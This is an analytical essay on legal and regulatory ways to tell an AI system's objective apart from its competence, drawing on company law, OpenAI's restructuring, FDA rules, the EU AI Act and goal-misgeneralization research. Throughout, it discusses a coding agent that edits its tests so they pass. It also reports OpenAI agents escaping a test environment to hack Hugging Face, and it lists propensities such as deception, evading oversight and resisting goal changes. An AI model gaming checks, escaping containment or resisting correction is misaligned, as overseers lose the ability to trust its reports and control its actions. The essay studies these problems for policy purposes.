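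Limits on purpose are harder to apply when a decision has mixed motives. An Australian judge, Sir Owen Dixon, warned in 1938 that such cases could require "an almost infinite analysis of the fears and desires" behind a decision. Lord Sumption would ask whether the board would have made the same decision without the improper purpose. Only one of the other four judges joined him on this point, and the rest left it open. His test could have changed the result in *Eclairs*, because the trial judge thought it "virtually inevitable" that the board would have suspended the votes even without the improper purpose, but the company had not argued this in time.

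The suspension of votes was consistent with either purpose, much as the coding agent's pass rate was consistent with two histories. The court could still decide which purpose it served because the court knew the circumstances of the decision and lawyers could cross-examine the directors. *Eclairs* is good evidence that judges can enforce a purpose nobody wrote down, and fairly quickly, since the trial judge decided the case within three months. It is much weaker evidence that they could do the same for a trained model, because courts have spent centuries judging people's explanations of their own conduct and have almost no experience with a model's.

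### Loyalty and care

Directors' duties already separate something like an objective from something like performance. The duty of loyalty concerns whose ends a director serves, and the duty of care concerns how well the director does the job. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), a case about a solicitor, Lord Justice Millett said that a servant who "loyally does his incompetent best" for his master is not unfaithful. The distinction has practical effect in Delaware, where a company's charter can free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith.

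This only partly matches the distinction between objective and performance, because the duty of loyalty settles whom directors must serve but mostly leaves open what they must do. The directors who took the dressmaking company in *Re Jon Beauforte* into veneered panels may have been entirely loyal to its shareholders. The JKX directors also meant to benefit their company, yet they used a power for an improper purpose. A limit on what an AI system pursues would therefore look more like the proper-purpose duty than the duty of loyalty.

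Loyalty and care can also be hard to tell apart. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court treated directors who knowingly failed to oversee their company as disloyal, but an outsider who can't tell what they knew may think they were merely careless. The test-editing agent poses a similar difficulty.

The comparison also leaves out training. In company law, it is reasonable to assume that a director who takes an accounting course keeps the same loyalties. Assuming the same of a model after further reinforcement learning requires evidence.

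### Charities and councils

English charity law has a rule very close to an objective-change rule. A charitable company can become far better at feeding people without anyone's permission, but under the Charities Act 2011 it needs the Charity Commission's consent to change its charitable purposes. When deciding, the Commission considers how similar the new purposes are to the old ones and whether they suit current conditions.

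Part of the old penalty also still applies to charities. The Companies Act 2006 generally protects people who deal with a company acting outside its constitution, but if the company is a charity, section 42 protects them only if they did not know it was a charity, or if they paid full value and did not know the act was unauthorised. The stricter rule makes sense because a charity has no owners with money at risk. Donors have already given their money away, and the people the charity helps are often too scattered to sue, so a public official usually has to enforce the purpose.

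The harshest modern example comes from local government. In the 1980s, Hammersmith and Fulham, a London council, made almost 600 interest-rate swaps. In a swap, two parties exchange interest payments on a notional sum, with one typically paying a fixed rate and the other a variable one. The council's notional sums came to about £6 billion, while its debt was about £390 million. It stood to gain if interest rates fell, but they roughly doubled between 1988 and 1989. The council's auditor, Anthony Hazell, asked the courts to declare the swaps unlawful.

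In *Hazell v Hammersmith and Fulham* (1991), the House of Lords held that all of the council's interest rate swaps were void. The Court of Appeal had distinguished them by purpose, upholding those that managed the risk on the council's own debt and striking down speculation. The Lords reasoned that a council has only the powers that statute gives it, and that swaps were neither part of Parliament's detailed scheme for council borrowing nor incidental to it. Judges therefore didn't have to examine the motive for each swap, but the ruling also invalidated the prudent ones.

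The decision protected local taxpayers at the banks' expense. More than a hundred councils had made similar deals, and by common estimates the banks lost around £600 million. Courts later let the parties recover their net payments under the void contracts, but not the profits they had expected. Parliament then softened the limit, as it had for companies. A 1997 Act protected lenders and contractors on certain contracts if the council certified that it had the power to make them. The Localism Act 2011 gave English councils a general power to do what individuals may do, subject to restrictions in other laws.

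### Who enforces a benefit corporation's purpose?

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company that also commits to a public benefit. Delaware calls its version a public benefit corporation (PBC) and requires its charter to name at least one specific benefit. The directors must balance that benefit against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of other people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Under the statute, they meet this duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it. A board can favour profit often and still pass this test.

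Stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because those people would gain from the stated benefit. Delaware therefore gives the main right to enforce the purpose to investors who may lose money if the company pursues it. *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause* describes the clause as a tool for creating and coordinating commitments. That seems right while the investors share the purpose, but the clause offers little protection once they stop caring about it.

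### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. It later ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary, and in 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's control of that business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state could intervene because its attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity". After the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control and turned the business into a public benefit corporation.

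In October 2025, Delaware and California attached conditions to OpenAI's restructuring of its for-profit arm as a public benefit corporation (PBC). The PBC's mission must be identical to the nonprofit's, and the nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, so they do not balance it against investors' interests as they usually would. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even when the release would be allowed under OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

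The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) from the California Attorney General's Office adds a procedure for changing the company's purpose. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend its mission, and the nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the change, and disputes under the agreement go to a San Francisco court. OpenAI does not have to give this notice when it trains a more capable model. The agreement therefore comes close to an objective-change rule for the company, although it gives the attorney general only notice and no express veto.

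The conditions govern what OpenAI's directors pursue, and only indirectly what its models pursue. If a model's learned objective changed in training, the mission would stay the same and nobody would have to give notice of the change. The safety committee could stop the model's release, but only if someone told it about the change.

Critics doubt that the nonprofit will use its powers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement, reports that OpenAI met the minimum requirement for separate directors, but that only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors do not also sit on the PBC's board. The mission is also so broad that directors could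 defend almost any product as a benefit to humanity. The requirement to put the mission first on safety issues is more specific, and a court could probably apply it more easily.

### What courts and regulators have done since

Elon Musk, who put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, sued its leaders for breach of charitable trust. The suit sought $150 billion for a charitable trust and asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure (Fortune, 2026). In May 2026 an advisory jury deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Musk promised to appeal (Washington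 Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

The new arrangements were tested two months later, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents running on experimental models escaped an isolated testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Delaware Department of Justice has since served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

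California sued OpenAI on November 16, naming both the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the PBC. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a challenge every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to stronger safeguards and published reports on the incident. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones.

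The complaint's heading cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Those laws let the state target misleading statements and dangerous conduct without proving that OpenAI's directors pursued the wrong purpose. This was probably the easier route, since a company can want to benefit humanity and still test dangerous agents carelessly. It also means no court has yet ruled on the substance of the best-known purpose limit on an AI developer.

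### What the surviving limits depend on

In the limits that still work, a court can read the purpose in a document or infer it from one, identifiable people have a duty to follow it, and someone has both the right and a reason to enforce that duty. JKX's directors had to follow the purpose behind one of their company's articles, and the shareholders who had lost their votes had good reason to sue. A statute set Hammersmith's powers, the council had to stay within them, and the auditor had to check its accounts. Benefit corporations are weaker mainly because the people their purpose is supposed to help cannot enforce it.

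An AI developer can meet all of these conditions for its own conduct. It can state a purpose, its directors can owe duties, and an attorney general can take it to court. The model cannot owe a duty in the same way, because a court can question or hold liable only the people behind it. A law could hold the developer responsible for the model's learned objective, but someone would still have to establish what that objective was.

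## Which AI rules already separate purpose from performance?

Product regulators regularly have to decide whether an updated product is still the one they approved. They usually hold the manufacturer to a written purpose and then decide which changes it may make within that purpose, without asking what the machine has learned.

### Improving a medical device without a new application

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked this method out in detail for AI. A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device normally has to make a new submission before selling the changed version. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The section covers every type of device,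 and FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, explains how the agency applies it to AI. Plans are optional and should include only changes that would otherwise need a new submission.

A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each change the manufacturer intends to make, and states whether the software will make it automatically and whether every copy will receive it. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will gather data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the current version of the guidance, keeps this structure.

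Every change in a plan must keep the device within its intended use, meaning its general purpose. Changes should usually also stay within the narrower indications for use, which cover matters such as the condition and the patients the device is for. The FDA allows limited exceptions, such as adding another compatible device or component to the indications, or retraining the software to suit a particular group within the patient population already approved. The agency encourages manufacturers to discuss any change to the indications with it first.

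The FDA illustrates the process with a hypothetical imaging system, sold together with an imaging drug, whose software analyses images in real time and highlights possible cancers for a closer look. The approved plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to speed up detection, as long as sensitivity (the share of cancers it highlights) and specificity (the share of harmless tissue it does not highlight) stay above set levels. The manufacturer follows the protocol, and the retrained version processes images 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy. The manufacturer can release it without a new submission but must document the change.

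The manufacturer then wants to sell a version for use with a different dose of the drug. The plan did not include this change, which could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, so the manufacturer must make a new submission.

The version for the new dose has the same purpose as the old one, to look for possible cancers, but it has to go back to the FDA because the agency has not reviewed the change. The faster version would probably have needed a new submission too if the manufacturer had retrained it by a method outside the protocol. The FDA therefore lets manufacturers improve performance without a new submission only in ways it has already reviewed, and the plan cannot change the device's purpose.

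This is stricter about performance than the objective-change rule would be, but it reveals little about what the software has learned. Suppose the retrained detector relied on a mark that one hospital's cameras leave on images of patients already suspected of having cancer. If the test images carried the same mark, the detector could pass every accuracy check. Testing under the protocol would expose the problem only if it included images without the mark. The FDA's guidance still defines AI in terms of "human-defined objectives", a qualifier the OECD has dropped, and its plans work best when the software's actual objective is the one a human defined.

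The plans offer some protection against gradual drift. The impact assessment compares each modified version with the original device, so a manufacturer cannot justify a long series of changes by comparing each version only with the last. Similarly, when a manufacturer seeks clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one that has a plan, the FDA compares the new device with the older one as it was before any planned changes.

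### When the EU treats a system as new

The EU AI Act gives purpose more weight. Its strictest product requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and evaluating students, as well as safety components of regulated products. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that it meets requirements such as those on data, human oversight and accuracy.

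The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the full text of the Act as it stood in July 2026. Article 3(12) still takes the intended purpose from the provider's own documents, and Article 3(18) defines performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". Under Article 3(23), a change made after release is a substantial modification if the original assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after any substantial modification.

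The European Commission's *Recital 128* comes closest to a rule on changes to a system's objective. When the intended purpose changes, the system "should be considered to be a new AI system". If a system keeps learning, changes to its algorithm and performance are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them.

Article 3(23) applies the exception for planned changes to all changes, including those that alter the purpose, whereas the recital mentions the exception only for learning systems. The difference probably matters little in practice, because a use that the provider planned for and assessed is already part of the intended purpose. But this means a provider could easily get around the rule by having a broad purpose assessed at the start.

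Under Article 25(1), a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the legal duties of its provider. So does anyone who gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chat system and writes a prompt that makes it rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system without retraining or otherwise changing the model.

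The Act also covers the training objective, since Annex IV requires the provider of a high-risk system to state in its technical documentation what the system "is designed to optimise for". A regulator could therefore compare the stated targets of an old and a new version. But changing the target requires a new assessment only if the change also affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

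For most of the listed uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, Article 43(2) of the EU's AI Act has the provider carry out the new assessment itself, without outside approval. In the case of a recruitment tool, the authorities can challenge the result later. Outside bodies have a role for some biometric systems and for many regulated products.

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains. The amendments postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, but kept the wording of the provisions about purpose and modification described here. They also specified the help that an original provider owes a customer who becomes the new provider,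 including information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

The requirements generally won't apply to high-risk systems already on the market on those dates unless their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. The test for older systems therefore depends on design rather than purpose, which gives their providers a reason to avoid major improvements.

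### A recruitment tool that changes a little at a time

Because the requirements are still to come, the modification test has to be judged on hypothetical cases. Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems, works through several in his CERRE paper, part of a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. He argues that routine updates should generally not require reassessment, but his examples are useful even if one rejects that recommendation.

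A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. It later also uses the system to evaluate staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the original assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification, because the Act lists promotion as a separate use and the new data and video analysis may create new risks.

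CERRE then changes one element at a time. The system still ranks job applicants in each case, but the answer becomes less certain. The retailer might use the system for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones. It might retrain the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which could slightly change the system's accuracy for different demographic groups. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one that is significantly more or less accurate.

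In the most revealing variant, the personnel department uses the vendor's settings, with no new data or code, to change how much each factor counts towards an applicant's score and to lower the cut-off for the shortlist. If it gives much more weight to weekend availability and much less to experience, the system favours different people, although its documented purpose is still to rank applicants against a profile. In ordinary language, the retailer has changed what the tool looks for. Whether this is a substantial modification under the Act depends on whether the original assessment covered such adjustments and whether the new weights affect compliance, for example by putting parents at a disadvantage.

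This example also shows that regulators can apply the Act to changed behaviour without deciding whether the system has a new objective. CERRE suggests that they look for new functions that raise the risk and for significant changes in performance, bias or robustness. If retraining led a high-risk system to cheat on its tests, the loss of real accuracy might be enough to require a new assessment. The regulator would not have to choose between the two histories of the cheating. However, a new tendency would not trigger the rule in this way if the system still met all its requirements.

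Providers can partly control where the line falls by choosing how broadly to describe the system in the initial assessment. The drafters of company objects did the same when they listed thirty kinds of business. Drafting broadly put almost no burden on them, whereas a provider that wants a broad purpose assessed has to show that the system meets the requirements across all of it. A broad description can also bring an otherwise ordinary system under the high-risk rules. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft would treat a system marketed as broadly applicable as having high-risk purposes unless the provider consistently excludes them. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples promoted such uses. If adopted, the guidelines would make careful drafting a less reliable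 way around legal limits than it was for companies.

Planned changes to one AI system can also make others work worse. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery for each patient. A second uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to decide how readily to raise an alarm after the operation. The provider of the first system recalibrates it on newer patient data, as planned, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The same risk score now means something slightly different, and the other two systems may work worse because nobody tested them with the new scores. No system's purpose has changed, and perhaps no single provider has made a substantial modification.

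### Purposes that nobody chose

The modification test compares a system with the version the provider assessed. A general-purpose assistant often has no such version because nobody has assessed it for a particular high-risk use. CERRE imagines a company that gives all its employees the same assistant. Some personnel staff use it to summarise CVs, and others begin asking it to compare candidates' skills and degrees, though they still make the final ranking by hand. At a university, teachers use one to write sample answers and then grade students against them. At some point the assistant is arguably serving a high-risk purpose, but no one has decided to turn it into a recruitment or grading system.

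Agents make this harder because they can plan tasks and use other software. Suppose a manager asks an agent with access to the company's files to reduce the cost of staffing next month's shifts. The agent might compare employees' performance and recommend whom to give fewer hours. Evaluating workers and allocating tasks according to their behaviour are both on the Act's high-risk list, but the manager asked only for lower costs. Article 25(1)(c) applies to people who modify a system's purpose, and it is hard to identify anyone who did so here. CERRE concludes that the article is poorly suited to systems whose "effective purpose emerges from their own autonomous behaviour".

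The EU could extend "intended purpose" to cover whatever an agent foreseeably does. That would put responsibility on a company able to prevent the problem, but it would also make nearly every capable agent a high-risk system, since these agents could do almost any office task. Alternatively, the EU could hold the company using the agent responsible for what it does in that company's systems, although that company may know less about the agent than its developer does. CERRE asks the Commission for guidance without choosing between these options. Both would assign responsibility for the agent's actions without revealing whether retraining had changed what the agent tends to pursue.

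### Systems that keep learning after release

Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn once it is in use are not a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". On that description, the system learns a better way to do the same job.

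Suppose a recruitment tool keeps learning from which applicants managers decide to interview. Over a year it becomes better at predicting their choices, partly by favouring people who resemble the existing staff. The provider planned for the rankings to adapt to managers' decisions, so whether the tool has gone beyond the plan depends on what the provider promised to keep constant. The tool might exceed a limit on differences between demographic groups, but it would still meet a target for agreement with managers. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort later learning, but it does not specify how much a planned change may alter what the system favours.

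The timing of assessment is another problem. A developer that retrains a model in the usual way can test the new checkpoint before release. A system that learns in use may change from day to day, and if each customer's copy learns separately, the copies will diverge. The version that passed the assessment may soon no longer be running anywhere. FDA officials recognise that automatic updates add complexity, and suggest that manufacturers set clear boundaries on how far they can go. The regulator then approves a range of behaviour instead of a fixed version. This can work if the important properties are measurable and someone keeps measuring them.

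CERRE would likewise limit the EU exemption to changes within the original risk assessment. It also suggests checking periodically whether small updates together amount to a substantial modification, though it notes the extra burden on companies. This is sensible and close to the FDA's practice of comparing each version with the original device. The check would work less well for agents that adapt by storing notes from earlier tasks, because their weights do not change and there may be no update to count. Article 43(4) does not define learning, so it is unclear whether such an agent "continues to learn".

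### Capabilities and propensities in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and these do not depend on an intended purpose. The AI Act requires the models' developers to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which are large-scale risks that arise from the models' advanced capabilities. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code drafted by independent experts. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

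The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities, or tendencies, as possible sources of risk. The capabilities include cyberattacks, planning over long periods, evading human oversight and automating AI research. The propensities include misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, resistance to having goals changed, and "colluding" with other AI systems. Deception appears on both lists.

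The Code does not separate capabilities from propensities perfectly. Its list of propensities also includes inventing false information and "lack of performance reliability", which many people would call failures of capability. A perfect division isn't necessary, because developers must evaluate both and describe both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also explain how versions planned for the next six months may differ in each, and submit a specification of how they intend the model to behave, including the principles it should follow and which instructions should take priority. The AI Office can therefore compare what the developer wanted with what the tests found, which roughly means comparing the intended objective with the learned one.

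When developers decide whether a risk is acceptable, the Code requires them to define levels of risk in terms of capabilities. Taking propensities into account is optional, even for loss of control, which the Code says may emerge from misalignment and power-seeking. Two models with the same capabilities could therefore be at the same level even if one was much more likely to resist correction.

The Code probably gives capabilities priority in its risk levels for two reasons. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", so the Code has to start there. The levels must also be measurable, and propensities are harder to measure. Giving capabilities priority is also cautious, since a developer cannot move a dangerous model to a lower level merely by arguing that its propensities are benign. But a worse propensity need not move a model to a higher level either. It might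 still lead the developer to judge the risk unacceptable, because the developer must consider all the evidence from its evaluations when making that decision.

The Code's rule on updates comes closest to covering a change in a learned objective. A developer must update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code gives the example of a material change in the model's capabilities or propensities, such as one caused by further training. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the new version.

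A new tendency to deceive users could therefore require a new assessment even if the developer's documents and the model's test scores stayed the same. A large gain in capability could also require one, so developers can't improve performance freely. They don't need the AI Office's approval for the new version. The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable and sends the office its reasons. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act.

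### Addictive feeds and political neutrality

New York's SAFE for Kids Act and California's SB 976, both from 2024, restrict "addictive feeds" for children unless a parent consents. Both laws define such a feed mainly by whether it selects content using information about the user or the user's device, rather than by whether it aims to maximise time spent online. This test is easier to check than one based on the feed's objective, but it could miss a feed that maximises viewing time without using personal information and cover a personalised feed designed to encourage teenagers to go to bed.

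New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules, which the office proposed in September 2025. That same month, a federal appeals court declined to block California's limits on feeds in a case brought by a technology trade group. The court left individual companies free to challenge the limits based on how their own algorithms work. California's law initially covers only users whom a company actually knows to be children. From January 2027, companies must also determine users' ages.

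China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, come closer to limiting an objective. Article 8 prohibits companies from setting up algorithmic models that induce users to become addicted or spend excessively, and requires regular reviews of the models, their data and their results. A regulator could apply the prohibition to a training objective that rewards compulsive use. It could also look at the results, so a company might have to act even if it never intended to make its service addictive.

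In the United States, a July 2025 executive order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not "intentionally encode" partisan judgments in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order also requires models to behave neutrally. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The order applies only to federal purchases and does not stop a developer from selling a partisan model to anyone else. The ban on encoding partisan judgments is also limited to intentional acts, while a model can pick up a political slant from its training text without anyone intending it.

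### Which meaning of "objective" each rule reaches

The FDA's plans and the AI Act's test for a changed purpose both apply to the intended purpose. The AI Act's documentation requirement covers the training objective, but only by making the provider describe it. China's rule can cover the training objective and, because it also addresses results, part of the learned objective. The US order covers deliberate choices in training and, less precisely, the tendencies of the finished model. New York and California mostly regulate a system's inputs, so their laws don't fit any of the three meanings well. The Code of Practice covers the learned objective most directly, using the term "propensities".

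The coding agent that edits its tests would not normally be a high-risk system under the AI Act, since repairing software is not a listed use. Even if it were, retraining would not change its intended purpose, so it would need a new assessment only if it failed to meet the Act's other requirements. If the agent ran on one of the most capable general-purpose models, however, its new tendency to tamper with tests could require a developer following the Code to reassess the model. The developer might also have to reassess the model if it had instead become much better at honest repairs.

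## Can a learned system's objective be told apart from its competence?

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers to report on a model's capabilities and propensities separately. The objective-change rule would go further by attaching different legal consequences to changes in each. Both assume that one can change without the other, and that an observer could tell which had changed.

### The case for a separation

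The best-known argument for separating a system's objective from its competence is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. That skill is as useful for counting grains of sand as for curing a disease, so having more of it does not determine an agent's goal. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, or a system that badly wanted to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower claim, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist.

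Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is plausible, partly because he defines intelligence in a way that leaves out the choice of goals. But it only concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom notes that giving an intelligent system a particular goal might still be hard in practice, and the thesis does not cover how further training will affect the goals a model already has.

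The same paper also argues that agents with very different final goals would often pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation or preventing changes to their goals. A regulator who sees an agent resist being switched off therefore learns little about its final goals.

### The agent that ran past the coin

The coin-collecting agent described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained it on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent's only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. A program generated the levels, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a route, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers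 then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

An agent can miss the coin by dying or getting stuck, which is a failure of capability, or by running skilfully past it to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues counted these outcomes separately. The distinction between objective and competence is meaningful here because it predicts how the agent will fail.

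The success rate alone would have been misleading, because an agent can collect the coin in most levels without pursuing it. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) found that a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time and that the normally trained agent did less than four percentage points better. Even that gap might only have reflected skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The experiment also showed that changing the training levels can correct what the agent pursues. When just 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere. All these agents were rewarded for collecting the coin. A law that froze the reward code would have treated them as having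 the same objective, although some pursued the coin and others did not.

More skill is not always an improvement when an agent has the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent that understands its surroundings better may pursue the wrong goal more competently.

It is harder to say what the CoinRun agent was pursuing instead. "Move right" fits its behaviour, but so does "go to the tall wall". Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments that favoured moving right. They also proposed a formal test, which first asks whether the agent's path looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a fixed routine. If it does, the probability of each possible goal follows from Bayes' rule:

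P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is how likely the goal seemed before anyone watched the agent. The middle term is how likely an agent with that goal is to take that path, which depends on the agent's competence. The test therefore can't separate goals from competence without first making assumptions about both.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable. They studied how a machine might learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies to any agent.

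They assume that the observer knows the agent's entire *policy*, meaning what it would do in every possible situation. They then describe the policy as the result of a reward and a planner. The *reward* specifies how good each action is for the agent in each situation. The *planner* turns that reward into the policy, and includes all the agent's skills, mistakes and biases. If π is the policy, p the planner and R the reward, then p(R) = π.

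The theorem is that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The proof is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

Three coding agents could have different objectives and planning abilities yet behave identically, editing the test whenever they can. The first plans well and aims to make tests pass. The second aims to repair faults but plans poorly, treating a passing test as a repair. The third aims to make tests fail but always chooses the action that serves this aim worst.

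The difference between the first two accounts would matter under an objective-change rule. Even if everyone agreed that the approved version's objective was to repair faults, a regulator could argue that the new version's objective is to pass tests, so the developer needs fresh approval. The developer could reply that the objective is the same and the new version is worse at recognising a repair, which is a matter of performance. The third account is absurd, but no record of the agent's conduct could disprove it.

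### Simplicity and its limits

Scientists usually prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it, and find that preferring the simpler account does not solve the problem of telling a system's objective apart from its competence.

One reason a system's objective is hard to tell apart from its competence is that opposite descriptions of both can fit the same behavior. Suppose a planner pursues a reward sensibly. Negating both the planner and the reward gives an agent that wants the opposite but acts against its own wishes, so it behaves exactly as before. The negations add almost nothing to the program's length, and which version is slightly shorter can depend on the programming language. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to prefer the sensible agent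 to the perverse one.

Some very simple accounts are also useless. One gives the agent no goals and a planner that follows the policy by habit. Another rewards the agent for doing whatever it does, which makes every action a perfect choice. Both are close to the minimum length, because any full account has to generate the policy and these need little more than a description of it. Armstrong said in a talk that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational".

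The final step is weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account is longer than these useless ones, because it must also specify which actions are mistakes and how serious each mistake is. This could be wrong. If an agent's complicated behaviour comes from a goal and a method of pursuing it, describing them could be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. The same reasoning may also imply that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature, since one could describe the whole history of the universe with a single law that exactly these events occur. Physicists do not draw that conclusion. But the problem of the reversed account remains even if the conjecture is false.

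An observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about likely goals or about what counts as competent behaviour that observation alone cannot supply. One example is that the agent does not act against its own goals. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, denies that the theorem means people can't know anything about each other's aims. On an optimistic view, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases would let an algorithm identify many more, but on a pessimistic view the two are so entangled that the algorithm would keep making mistakes outside the examples.

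The coding agent is probably closer to the optimistic case, because programmers largely agree on what it means to fix a bug. An assistant that flatters its users would be harder to judge. It might aim to please them, or it might aim to help and overestimate how much praise helps, and people disagree about when praise counts as flattery.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

A regulator might not be able to avoid these difficulties by comparing the reward formulas used in training, even though those exist in writing, because different formulas can have exactly the same best behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. For example, developers can multiply every reward by the same positive number, or add certain bonuses, without changing which behaviour is best.

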